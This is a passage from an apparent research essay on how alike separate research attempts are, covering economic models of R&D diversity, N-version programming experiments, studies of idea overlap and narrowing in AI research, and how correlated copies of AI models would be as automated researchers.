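Competition can also affect how risky each draw is. Dasgupta and Maskin show that when teams' results are independent, competing teams take more risk than is best for society, as long as the density of results doesn't fall too quickly at the top. This might produce more extreme successes even in a field that explores too few approaches. But power-law tails don't meet this condition, so the theorem doesn't cover the case where a few results are worth far more than all the others.

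### Firms that block each other

A firm may pursue an approach mainly to keep a rival from succeeding with it. *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity* (Farrell, Gilbert and Katz, 2002) studies two firms that can each work on two paths to the same cost reduction. The first firm to succeed on a path gets a patent on that path only.

Suppose a firm earns 100 if it holds the only patent and 30 if a rival holds one too. A firm that expects to win the patent on the first path has a strong reason to work on the second as well, because beating a rival who would otherwise win there would earn it 70 more. Society gains nothing from that second success, because the two inventions do the same job, and society loses a competitor. Farrell and colleagues call this a "spoiler" strategy and show that it can lead to more variety than is socially desirable.

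Pre-emption can also lead competitors to choose the same project. Cardon and Sasaki (1998), in *Preemptive Search and R&D Clustering*, showed that firms racing for patents may all try to develop the same technology even when other technologies are equally promising and the firms learn nothing from each other. Choi and Gerlach considered products that need several patented components. A firm with a patent on one component can demand payment from a rival that has developed another, so firms rush to patent the easiest component and neglect the harder one.

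Letina's *The road not taken* (2016) leaves out patents and examines the effects of competition on variety and on duplication separately. In its model, firms choose from many approaches to one innovation. Only one approach will work, and the approaches are equally likely to be the right one and differ only in cost. Every firm that has developed the right approach gets the innovation, and the others can no longer compete.

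Suppose there are 100 approaches and three firms, each of which earns 100 with today's technology. A sole innovator would earn 1,000, two innovators would earn 300 each, and three would earn 150 each. Each approach has a 1% chance of being the right one, so a firm will pay up to 9 to develop one alone, which is 1% of the extra 900 it would earn. A second firm will join if the cost is no more than 3, and a third if it is no more than 1.5. All three firms will therefore develop the cheapest approaches, and none will develop an approach that costs more than 9.

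If two of the firms merge and profits with today's technology rise to 200 per firm, a sole innovator has only 800 to gain. The merger reduces variety, because approaches that cost between 8 and 9 are no longer worth developing, and it reduces duplication, because there is no third firm to duplicate the cheapest approaches. If tougher competition between the original three firms instead lowers their current profits to 50 and the profits of two joint innovators to 200 each, variety rises and duplication falls, because a firm will pay up to 9.5 to develop an approach alone but only 2 to duplicate one.

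Duplication has some benefit in this model, because customers pay less when several firms have the innovation. Letina still finds that, in a large class of models where firms sell identical products, the market invests too little in variety. This agrees with Dasgupta and Maskin, although the two models differ in how the results of different approaches are related. When only one approach can be right, two different approaches are negatively correlated, because if one succeeds, the other fails.

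The number of firms can also be a poor guide to the number of approaches, because one firm can pursue several. Farrell and colleagues discuss a 1987 result by Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, in which the number of firms doesn't affect the number of projects if firms sell identical products and compete fiercely on price. A project then pays only if no other project in the industry succeeds, whether the other project belongs to a rival or to the same firm. If independent projects cost 10 each, have a 30% chance of success and win 100 when they are the only success, the industry will run four of them, whether it has two firms or ten. Under milder competition the number of firms does matter, but adding firms can reduce the number of projects. In one of Farrell and colleagues' examples, the total number of projects is highest with four firms and falls when more enter.

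### Crowding into the most rewarding problems

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone works on the same problem. In *On the Direction of Innovation*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) study how a fixed number of researchers divide themselves among different problems. They find that too many researchers work on the problems with the highest returns, even when inventors receive the full social value of their inventions.

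Suppose two researchers can each work on one of two problems, one worth 100 and the other 80. A researcher working alone on either problem has a 30% chance of solving it, and two working independently on the same problem have a 51% chance. If both choose the more valuable problem, they produce an expected value of 51, or 25.5 each. If one switches, the total rises to 54, but the one who switches expects only 24. Both stay on the more valuable problem because part of each researcher's expected reward there comes from prizes the other would otherwise have won.

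In this example, crowding is wasteful when the second problem is worth between 70 and 85. If the researchers' attempts at the same problem have a correlation of 0.5, the wasteful range is wider, from 35 to 67.5. The researchers do spread out at a lower value, 67.5 instead of 85, because correlation makes sharing a problem less rewarding.

The bias grows when researchers can move on to other problems later. A valuable problem that nobody solves this year will still be there next year, so a planner would be in less of a hurry to solve it. Competing researchers have little reason to wait, because others will crowd into every good problem until it is no more rewarding than the rest. Those who lose a race also have to move to a new problem and perhaps learn a new area, and the winner doesn't bear that burden either. As a result, competing researchers solve the good problems too early and have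 fewer left to work on.

Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate that, for one standard type of patent race without later moves, the best allocation can be worth up to about 20% more than the market's. The gap is widest when problem values follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent near 1.35, close to the top of the range that Scherer and colleagues found. Hopenhayn and Squintani estimate that bad timing could cause far larger losses, though they describe their calculations as back-of-the-envelope.

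A problem can offer high returns because it is easy or cheap rather than important, so researchers may crowd into small improvements. Hopenhayn and Squintani cite Lee (2020), who found that a more valuable innovation can attract too few researchers if it is also harder to achieve. Large improvements are often difficult, so competition would be especially unhelpful for finding them.

The finding depends on duplication or the cost of switching problems. If researchers never duplicated each other's work and could switch problems at no cost, they should all work on the most valuable problem, finish it and go on to the next. The crowding arises because nobody owns the unsolved problems. Ordinary patents don't correct the bias because they give inventors rights to solutions.

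### When everyone judges prospects alike

Researchers can herd without racing for a prize if they agree on which line of work is most promising. Mandler (2011), in *Maximizing the value of science*, isolates this effect by assuming that no two scientists ever do the same project. Scientists choose one after another, and each picks the project with the highest expected value, whether it continues an existing field or starts a new one. They all have the same information and draw the same conclusions from it.

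In his model, new fields have an expected value of zero, so once any field has turned out well, its next project looks better than an untested idea. Every scientist then works in the field with the best record. Nobody is mistaken, unlike in Zollman's model, where an unlucky run of results misleads the group, and nobody is following better-informed colleagues. But a scientist who tried something new would let others build on it if it worked and ignore it if it didn't, and would get no reward for giving them that option.

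In the simplest version, all projects in a field have the same value, and the first project reveals it. Suppose the values of fields follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the best known field has a value of 1. The first project in a new field then has an expected value of 0, which is 1 less than a project in the best known field. On average, it adds 0.083 to the value of each later project, because later scientists will switch only if the new field is better. Exploring is therefore worthwhile for society if at least 13 more projects will follow, but no scientist who cares only about the value of their own project would do it. If the best known field has a value of 2, exploring is worthwhile only if about 236 more projects will follow.

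Mandler's main historical example is particle physics in the late 1960s. Much of the profession had rejected quantum field theory in favour of the "bootstrap model", which was particularly popular on the west coast of the United States. A group of Soviet physicists, far away and largely out of touch with the physicists there, kept working on gauge theories, a kind of quantum field theory. Gauge theories later became the basis of the standard model, which describes three of the fundamental forces, and the bootstrap model faded away.

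Mandler formalises this by dividing scientists into countries that can't build on each other's results. If a country's fields have all disappointed, its scientists have to start a new one, even if another country has found a moderately good field. If communication then opens up, those scientists join the moderately good field instead, and the search for a better one can stop too soon. But isolation can also leave some countries working on poor projects for years while others have much better ones. One successful group of isolated physicists illustrates how isolation can help, but doesn't show how often it does.

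Shared beliefs are most likely to produce herding when researchers' rewards don't depend on how many others work on the same thing. Mandler's scientists have no reason to avoid a crowd, because there is always another worthwhile project in the same field. In a race for one prize, a crowded approach becomes less attractive even if everyone agrees that it is the most likely to work. Das and Klein (2020), in *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?*, describe a race in which a shared belief does no harm. Two firms competing for a patent choose over time between a traditional method and an innovative one, and always agree on how likely the innovative method is to be good. If they are equally able to use the innovative method, they choose exactly as they would if they were cooperating.

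### How well the models fit AI labs

Dasgupta and Maskin's assumption that unusual projects cost more probably fits AI labs well. A lab that has built its hardware, software and team around one method would have to replace or adapt much of that to pursue a very different one. It also can't easily compare an untested method with one refined over years. A lab may be able to afford small experiments on many different methods, but it can afford few of its largest training runs, so it has more reason to use conventional methods for those.

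The winner-takes-all assumption fits less well, because several labs can sell similar models at the same time and competitors often match a released capability within months. If a lab earns almost as much when a rival also succeeds as when it succeeds alone, it has little reason to avoid the rival's approach and should choose the approach most likely to work. That would make labs' projects more alike than in Dasgupta and Maskin's model.

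Fast copying could partly reverse this. Suppose that in the earlier example the teams share the prize equally whenever either succeeds, because the loser can copy the winner immediately. The team with the option of the unrelated 20% approach now switches to it, since half of 44% is more than half of 40.5%. The team also benefits when its rival succeeds, so it has a reason to care about the chance that either does. But if the unrelated approach costs more money instead of being less likely to succeed, the team still pays the full cost for half the benefit. It could also save money by doing no research and waiting to copy its rival.

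Pre-emption probably matters less in AI than in industries where patents can close off a whole approach. A lab that keeps a training method secret can't stop another lab from discovering and using it. Letina's model matches AI in this respect, but it assumes that only one approach can work. In AI, however, several improvements to an AI model may work at once, and a lab can often combine them.

The crowding that Hopenhayn and Squintani describe seems more plausible for AI. Labs compete for many of the same customers, and everyone can see from public tests which abilities are in demand. The supply of experienced researchers is also fairly fixed in the short run, as in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model. But Hopenhayn and Squintani assume that everyone knows what each problem is worth before solving it, which is realistic for a familiar product but not for an idea whose uses nobody has imagined.

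Mandler's model only partly fits labs. Researchers at different labs read the same papers and sometimes change employers, which gives them similar views of what is promising. But a lab can keep a new line of work secret and do the follow-up projects itself. Mandler shows that such secrecy makes exploration more attractive, because the explorer keeps more of what the exploration leads to. Secrecy also prevents labs from seeing when they have all had the same idea. Two labs could each assign a team to an approach they believe is original, when both got it from the same published paper.

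## How alike human researchers' attempts are

The most direct way to measure how similar separate attempts are is to give many people the same problem, keep them apart and record every result, including the failures. Software engineers did this in the 1980s because lives were starting to depend on whether separately written programs would fail together. The Airbus A310, for example, ran two such programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed. Engineers call this use of separately written programs N-version programming. If the versions fail independently, the chance that several fail on the same input is the product of their failure rates, which is tiny.

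### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program, from the same specification, to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. The experimenters then ran the programs on a million new inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

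Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 7 in 10,000. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, compared with fewer than one expected.

Separate training did not prevent shared faults, since each one the experimenters had examined involved programs from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The student with the most professional experience of such systems shared several faults with the others.

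If each program is a draw, the best draw falls short on an input when every program fails on it. The effective number is then log P / log F(x), where P is the chance that all the programs fail on an input and F(x) is the chance that a single program does. Two programs count as 1.55 independent ones, three as 1.9, four as 2.2 and five as 2.6, averaged over all possible groups of the 27 programs. When one program has failed on an input, a second has a 1.8% chance of failing on it too, 26 times the usual rate. When two have failed, a third has an 8.5% chance of failing.

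Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the shared faults. In one of their own experiments, six programs contained 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that different faults can make programs fail on the same input, and that the critics had not tested whether failures coincided. A NASA-led group tested this on 20 programs, using a development method close to the critics' own, and also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

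Redundancy still helped a great deal. In the original experiment, a majority vote among three programs reduced the failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been roughly 0.000001.

### Some problems are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that people can work in complete isolation and still fail together. For each input, let d be the share of all potential programmers whose version would fail on it. Two programmers picked at random both fail on that input with probability d². If p is the average of d over all inputs, then

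P(both fail) = average of d² = p² + variance of d.

If two separately written programs failed independently, both would fail on a randomly chosen input with probability p², where p is the average probability that one program fails. The actual probability is p² plus the variance in failure probability across inputs. This variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so only then do the programs fail independently.

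Suppose a tenth of inputs each cause one program in ten to fail, and the rest cause no failures. A single program fails on 1% of inputs on average. Two programs both fail on 0.1%, ten times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent, so they count as 1.5 independent draws. In this example, n programs count as (n + 1)/2 draws.

These figures don't carry over directly to research, where most attempts at a hard problem fail. If we reverse the example, each researcher has a 10% chance of solving one problem in ten and no chance of solving the others. Two researchers now count as 1.9 draws, because they seldom both succeed. But a thousand count as only about 10, because they solve nearly everything in the tenth that can be solved. Variation in difficulty thus acts as a common component, which barely reduces the effective number of draws in a small field of researchers but removes almost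 all of them in a large one.

Testing can also make attempts more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs that improve through debugging, and examines the trade-off between making each version more reliable and keeping the versions diverse. AI labs that refine their models against the same public tests may face a similar trade-off.

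### How often people have the same idea

A program has one correct output for each input, so programmers can differ only in their errors. People looking for new products can differ far more. In *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, Kornish and Ulrich (2011) collected 1,368 ideas from five groups of 47 to 63 business and engineering students. The members of each group worked separately on one theme, such as products for college students or technology for classrooms, and typically submitted five ideas each. Another 230 students then read lists of about 80 ideas and marked those that were identical or nearly identical.

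Few ideas were repeated. Between 87% and 96% of the ideas in each group were distinct when two ideas counted as identical only if at least 70% of the raters who saw the pair said they were.

The repeats make it possible to estimate how many ideas the group could have had. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by catching fish, releasing them and counting how often they catch the same one again. Suppose 100 people each submit one idea, and 95 of the ideas are distinct. The 100 submissions form 4,950 pairs. If the pool contains T equally likely ideas, each pair matches with probability 1/T. About five matches among 4,950 pairs suggest that T is around 990. Kornish and Ulrich use the formula

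u = T(1 − e^(−N/T)),

where N is the number of submissions and u the number of distinct ideas. With N = 100 and u = 95, it gives T = 966.

For their own data, they estimated pools of about 1,100 ideas for classroom technology and 2,100 to 2,700 for the broader themes. These estimates have wide uncertainty ranges, such as about 800 to 1,500 for classroom technology.

Coverage, the share of the pool that at least one person has tried, was therefore about a quarter for classroom technology and lower for the other themes. Repeats would have become much more common if the groups had kept going. A thousand submissions on classroom technology would contain about 660 distinct ideas, and ten thousand would contain about 1,100, nearly the whole pool.

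All of this depends on what counts as the same idea. The next table gives the number of distinct items in two of the groups, with the estimated pool size in brackets. The estimates for needs and categories allow for some being more popular than others.

| Two ideas count as the same if | Products for students, 290 ideas | Classroom technology, 311 ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of raters call them identical | 271 (2,115) | 271 (1,103) |
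| 50% of raters call them identical | 252 (about 1,000) | 216 (about 400) |
| They meet the same specific need | 147 (225) | 99 (116) |
| They belong to the same general category | 88 (103) | 62 (69) |

The 311 classroom ideas could count as 271 draws or as 62. The higher number is closer if success depends mainly on the details of a product. The lower number is closer if success depends mainly on whether anyone wants that kind of product, because then the ideas in a category succeed or fail together. The students had found about 90% of the categories but only a quarter of the individual ideas.

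The estimate can also miss many rare ideas. Suppose half of all submissions come from 100 popular ideas and half from 10,000 rare ones. Most matches would be among the popular ideas, so the method would estimate a pool of about 400 ideas instead of 10,100. Kornish and Ulrich's estimates rose only slightly when they relaxed the assumption that all ideas are equally likely, but they based the pattern of popularity on the ideas they had already observed. The estimate also depends on who produces the ideas. Kornish and Ulrich point out that schoolchildren, engineers and surgeons would come up with different ideas for surgical instruments.

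Unusual ideas were not rated more highly. In five of Kornish and Ulrich's ten comparisons, ideas that resembled more of the others got significantly better scores from fellow students, and they never got significantly worse ones. This only slightly eases the worry about duplication, because the comparisons use average scores on a ten-point scale, which can't show that one idea is a thousand times as valuable as the rest.

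### Familiar and new questions in science

Nobody can keep working scientists apart and give them all the same task, so studies of real research rely on publications. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, used about 6.5 million abstracts from biomedicine and chemistry. They linked two chemicals whenever both appeared in the same article, and checked whether an earlier article had already linked them.

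Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of published links between chemicals repeated known ones, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals, and 1.8% involved a chemical that had not appeared before. These shares barely changed, although the number of untried links for every known one rose from 22 in 1983 to 188 in 2008. Foster and colleagues infer that scientists increasingly preferred familiar links.

A thousand published links would amount to 142 draws if repeats counted for nothing, but that estimate is far too low, because two articles that mention the same pair of chemicals may report entirely different experiments. Many of the untried links are also pointless. The figures are better evidence of where scientists look than of how often they duplicate each other's work.

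Novel work may matter more for the frontier than its share suggests. Articles with only known links received 8.4 citations on average, compared with 11.0 for those with a new link and 12.9 for those with a new chemical. Citations also varied more for the rarer kinds of work. But a project with a new link would have to succeed at least 76% as often as a conventional one to earn as many citations on average, which Foster and colleagues consider unlikely. So the safer project is usually the better choice for a scientist who wants citations, as it is for the competing teams in Dasgupta and Maskin's model.

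Repeating work helps check earlier results, but less so when the same circle of people does the checking. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* examines claims about how drugs interact with genes, and finds that claims from communities of closely connected teams were less likely to replicate. Ten agreeing papers from such a community may provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones.

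### Is AI research narrowing?

AI researchers seem to have become more alike in what they study. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) measured the variety of topics in preprints in several ways, and concluded that it had grown in the early years of deep learning, then stagnated and perhaps begun to shrink. Companies covered a narrower range of topics than universities did, and elite American universities that often collaborated with companies covered a narrower range than other universities.

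More recent data show a similar pattern. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the vocabulary of randomly chosen pairs of papers, drawn from 2.5 million published between 2015 and 2025. The difference between typical pairs stayed about the same in physics and mathematics. In computer science, pairs became steadily more similar as researchers gathered around deep learning and then generative AI. This trend began well before large language models came into wide use and has slowed slightly since 2021.

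Papers can also become more alike for reasons unrelated to their ideas. Biomedical papers appeared to become much more alike after 2022, but most of the apparent change disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases from standard passages on matters such as licensing and authors' roles.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted topics in 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences. Until 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword that mentioned language models. In 2025, 3,720 did, or 19% of that year's total. But the conferences grew so fast that the number of papers without such a keyword also nearly doubled, from about 8,400 in 2022 to about 16,100 in 2025. By this count, language models have taken a larger share of the field without reducing the amount of other work.

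*How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compares AI papers from 2022–2024 with those from 2019–2021 and finds that the number of papers on some older machine-learning topics, including graph learning, fell in absolute terms. Khanbayov and Kurban, however, found steady growth for graph neural networks. The two studies use different papers and define topics differently, which may be enough to explain the disagreement.

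None of these trends can be converted into an effective number of independent draws. The 3,720 papers on language models could each contain a different idea. But they all depend on how far language models can go, so the shift toward them probably makes the common component larger. If language models reached a ceiling, a fifth of the field's papers would be affected at once, compared with less than a twentieth in 2022.

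These studies all compare topics. None measures how similar different AI labs' methods are, and it is unclear whether anyone published such a measurement in 2025 or 2026. Researchers can test how similar AI models' outputs are, but two labs could use quite different methods to train models that behave alike.

### AI tools and the range of topics

Scientists in other fields may become more alike by adopting the same AI tools. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and identified about 311,000 that used AI. Most of these used older machine-learning methods, not language models. They converted each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew equal-sized batches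 of papers that did and did not use AI, and measured how far each batch extended from its centre.

The batches that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range than those that didn't. This held in all six sciences and in more than 70% of about two hundred subfields. Papers that cited the same AI-assisted work were also 22% less likely to cite each other, which suggests that more people were working on the same popular problem without building on each other's results. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations, so individual scientists have little reason to avoid using it.

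The 4.63% narrower range refers to the distance from the centre of a batch to its most remote paper. It is a poor guide to how tightly the other papers cluster, so it doesn't mean 4.63% fewer draws. A second measure, which reflects how papers spread across topics, also showed more concentration for AI-assisted work. The most likely reason is that AI tools work best where data are plentiful. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated in topics with abundant data and had almost no relation to a topic's earlier impact or funding priority. They caution that they can't fully establish causation.

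This is compatible with Bekkerman and colleagues' finding that physics has stayed as varied as before. AI-assisted papers make up only 0.75% of Hao and colleagues' sample, so even a marked narrowing among them would barely change the average for a whole science. Hao and colleagues also left out computer science and mathematics, so their results don't cover AI research.

### Attempts that never become papers

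Knight and Leveson could calculate how often attempts failed together because they recorded every failure. Published papers mostly record successes, which can bias estimates of overlap in either direction.

Published papers can make researchers' attempts look more varied than they are. If a hundred teams try the same obvious idea and it fails, most won't publish the failure. Each may then publish a different project, so the literature will show a hundred distinct projects and few if any of the failed attempts they had in common. A team that loses a race to publish may also drop its project or change it enough to seem original, which hides some simultaneous discoveries.

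Published papers can also make researchers' attempts look more alike than they are, because unusual projects probably fail more often. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that their data exclude failed projects. In those data, 14.2% of published links were new. If attempts at new links were half as likely to reach publication as attempts at known ones, about 25% of all attempts would have been at new links. If they were a quarter as likely, the share would be about 40%.

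Gaps in the literature are just as hard to interpret, because a gap may be a draw that nobody has tried or one that was tried and failed. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* reports that scientists connect only a small percentage of the known facts about compounds, genes and diseases, and are quicker to connect facts from papers that are close together in the citation network. It offers three possible reasons why the other combinations are missing: nobody had the resources, nobody was interested, or people tried them and got negative results.

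Clinical trials give a better view of attempts, because registries list many drugs that later fail. *The clinical trials puzzle* describes how drug developers keep returning to proteins that others have already targeted. It reports an average of only 21 new targets a year, while 175 drugs, or 17% of the total, were aimed at a single protein. These drugs differ, and one may work where another doesn't. But if the protein played no part in a disease, every drug that relied on it to treat that disease would probably fail.

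## Copies of one AI model as researchers

Drug developers who target the same protein still differ in training and experience, but copies of one AI model all have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). They have therefore learned the same things from the same data, and if the model underrates a method, every copy starts out underrating it. The copies differ only in their prompts (the instructions they receive), their context (the papers, code and results in front of them) and sampling (the random choices each makes while writing).

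Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the computing power needed to train a leading model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Counting each copy as a new researcher could therefore overstate the number of independent draws far more than counting similar people separately does.

### Many samples from one distribution

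For a fixed prompt and context, an AI model gives every possible answer some probability. Repeated samples are independent draws from that one distribution, so the independent-draws model describes them exactly. But nobody knows in advance whether a good idea has a reasonable chance of being drawn.

Suppose one model in ten can propose a certain idea and does so in 1% of its samples. The other nine never propose it, and nobody knows which model is which. A single sample from a model picked at random then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing the idea. These are the results for 1,000 samples:

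| Source of the samples | Chance that at least one contains the idea | Effective number of draws |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 10% | 105 |
| Ten models, 100 samples each | 48% | 655 |
| 1,000 models, one sample each | 63% | 1,000 |

Even a million samples from one model would have only a 10% chance of containing the idea, because most models can't produce it at all.

It is an extreme assumption that a model would never propose a particular idea. If it proposes the idea once in 100,000 samples, a million samples will almost certainly include it, and no human team could make that many attempts. Changing the prompt or context also changes the distribution of ideas the model proposes. Two copies that have spent a week on different experiments have different results to build on and will often suggest different next steps. One model can therefore produce many distributions, but the same weights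 influence all of them.

### How much other models add

Models from different companies share many of their mistakes, which limits the benefit of using several of them instead of copies of one. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

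Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. In one case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

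Random guessing is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. These figures also don't include how often both models are wrong, which matters more for the chance that every attempt fails.

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which every firm has the same job description, picks a language model at random to rate applicants, and interviews the top quarter. If 20 firms' ratings were unrelated, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. In the simulation about 20% got none, which is what five or six firms with unrelated ratings would produce. Some of this agreement is correct, because some applicants really are poor matches for the job, and some arises because firms will have picked the same model.

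How much extra researchers help depends partly on whether anyone can recognise the best answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so other models correctly answered most of the questions the best one missed, though some may have guessed. A lawyer can't easily tell which of 15 conflicting opinions is right, but an AI researcher can often use 15 conflicting proposals, because running an experiment may reveal which one works.

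### Similar answers to open-ended questions

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Such requests leave more room for variety than multiple-choice tests. A text-comparison program scored the similarity of each pair of answers, with 1 meaning that it placed both in the same position. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Random pairs of answers scored 0.1 to 0.2.

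Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that random pairs have little in common because they mostly answer different requests. They instead measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as calling time a river and calling it a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of pairs did. The models' answers are therefore more alike than different ideas would be, but by much less than the original comparison suggested.

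Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly by asking 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. The 617 answers that used a single metaphor contained only 11 different comparisons. Weighted by how common each was, these 11 had the same variety as 1.86 equally common comparisons. This is another kind of effective number, and it can be low even when a few answers contain rare ideas that matter for the frontier.

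Most of the rare comparisons came from answers that offered several metaphors. Those answers included 26 comparisons found in none of the single-metaphor answers. Asking one copy for a long list of ideas may therefore produce a wider range than asking many copies for one idea each, because a single copy has its earlier ideas in context when it writes the next one.

Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics in the study, and people often compare time to a river too. Neither study compared models with people. But according to Kim and colleagues, Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett found in 2025 that language models' answers to creative tasks were much more similar to each other than people's were. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) likewise finds that people working without AI produced the most varied product ideas.

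### Making copies differ

Different prompts can make one model's answers more varied, but the size of the effect depends on the measure. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the prompt, including one that told the model to work out what most language models would write and then do something else. All five increased the variety of the text. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% of classifiable answers to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. If every copy avoids the same obvious answer, many may choose the same second one.

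The study of product ideas found that assigning the model different personas and practical constraints significantly improved variety, while having an agent repeatedly revise its ideas to make them bolder reduced it. The agent's ideas scored 0.575 on a scale where higher scores mean more variety, compared with 0.739 when a person chose the problem and AI worked out the solution. Making each idea bolder therefore doesn't ensure variety, since all the copies can become bold in the same way.

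Letting copies talk to each other has mixed effects. *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) reports that research ideas became more varied with more agents, longer discussions and more varied personas. But *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) warns that some forms of interaction make agents converge too early, as copying did in the simulations of human groups. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points out that a proposal from such a group isn't an independent sample, because it grew out of a shared conversation.

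### Variety in research ideas

In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had a language model generate 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics in language processing. Only about 200 ideas per topic were distinct. Kornish and Ulrich's formula would imply that the model could generate only about 200 distinct ideas per topic and had already produced nearly all of them. Like Kornish and Ulrich's own estimates, this one could miss many rare ideas and depends on what counts as a duplicate.

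*IDEAgent* (2026) describes existing idea generators as still prone to producing similar ideas, or many that are trivial, unsound or unclear, and proposes searching for quality and variety together. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) compares several systems and finds that The AI Scientist, running on GPT-5.4, produced the least original ideas, though they were among the easiest to carry out. A system that builds proposals by rearranging concepts from earlier papers did better on one measure of novelty. Originality doesn't guarantee variety, however, because a thousand copies could all have the same original idea.

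*Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026) measures correlation among ideas directly. In it, AI agents turn investment reports into signals that predict share prices, over several rounds of testing. The average correlation among an agent's candidates in the same round was 0.31 and 0.37 for two GPT models, and 0.54 and 0.62 for two others. If the quality of ideas were normally distributed with the same correlations, a thousand ideas would count as about 170 independent draws at a correlation of 0.31 and about 27 at 0.62. These counts are only illustrations, because two signals can be closely correlated without being equally good.

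The agents' searches also narrowed over time. By the sixth round, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had an average of six hypotheses left, while GPT-6.1 Sol had about 15. In one task, DeepSeek's agent spent the later rounds almost entirely changing the weights of three signals. It ended with four usable signals and scored 53.8 points, while Sol ended with nine and scored 94.3.

Among the 28 runs, those with more similar ideas tended to score lower (rank correlation −0.43). Part of this correlation probably comes from the scoring, since an agent can't add a signal that is too correlated with those it already has. Better models may also produce more varied ideas without the variety causing their higher scores.

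*FML-bench* (2025) partly separates these possibilities. Among agents using the same language model, those that explored more widely tended to do better on machine-learning research tasks. But when the agent software stayed the same and the model changed, variety alone did not determine performance, because models also differ in how well they reason and write code.

The best evidence that variety itself helps comes from *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025). Across about 11,000 attempts at MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, agents with more varied initial ideas did better. When the team changed the prompts to make the ideas less varied, performance fell. One reason is that an agent with several different plans is less likely to fail completely when it can't get one to work. The competitions have clear scores, so the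 result is weaker evidence about open-ended research.

### The exponent λ

Forecasts of how fast AI could improve by doing its own research depend on how much each extra copy adds. In Forethought's example of a simple feedback loop, one copy of a model writes one paper a month. Two papers make the software efficient enough to run two copies on the same hardware, so the first doubling takes two months. The second doubling requires three papers, which two copies write in a month and a half. Progress speeds up even though each doubling takes more papers than the last.

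The example assumes that two copies do twice as much useful work as one. Growth models such as Jones's allow for duplicated work by counting n researchers as n^λ. With λ = 0.6, two copies do as much as 1.5 researchers who never duplicate each other's work. The second doubling then takes 1.98 months, barely less than the first. With λ = 0.5, it takes 2.1 months, so progress slows down.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a fuller model. Leaving out constants, it is

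growth rate of software = (L^α × C^(1−α))^λ / S^β.

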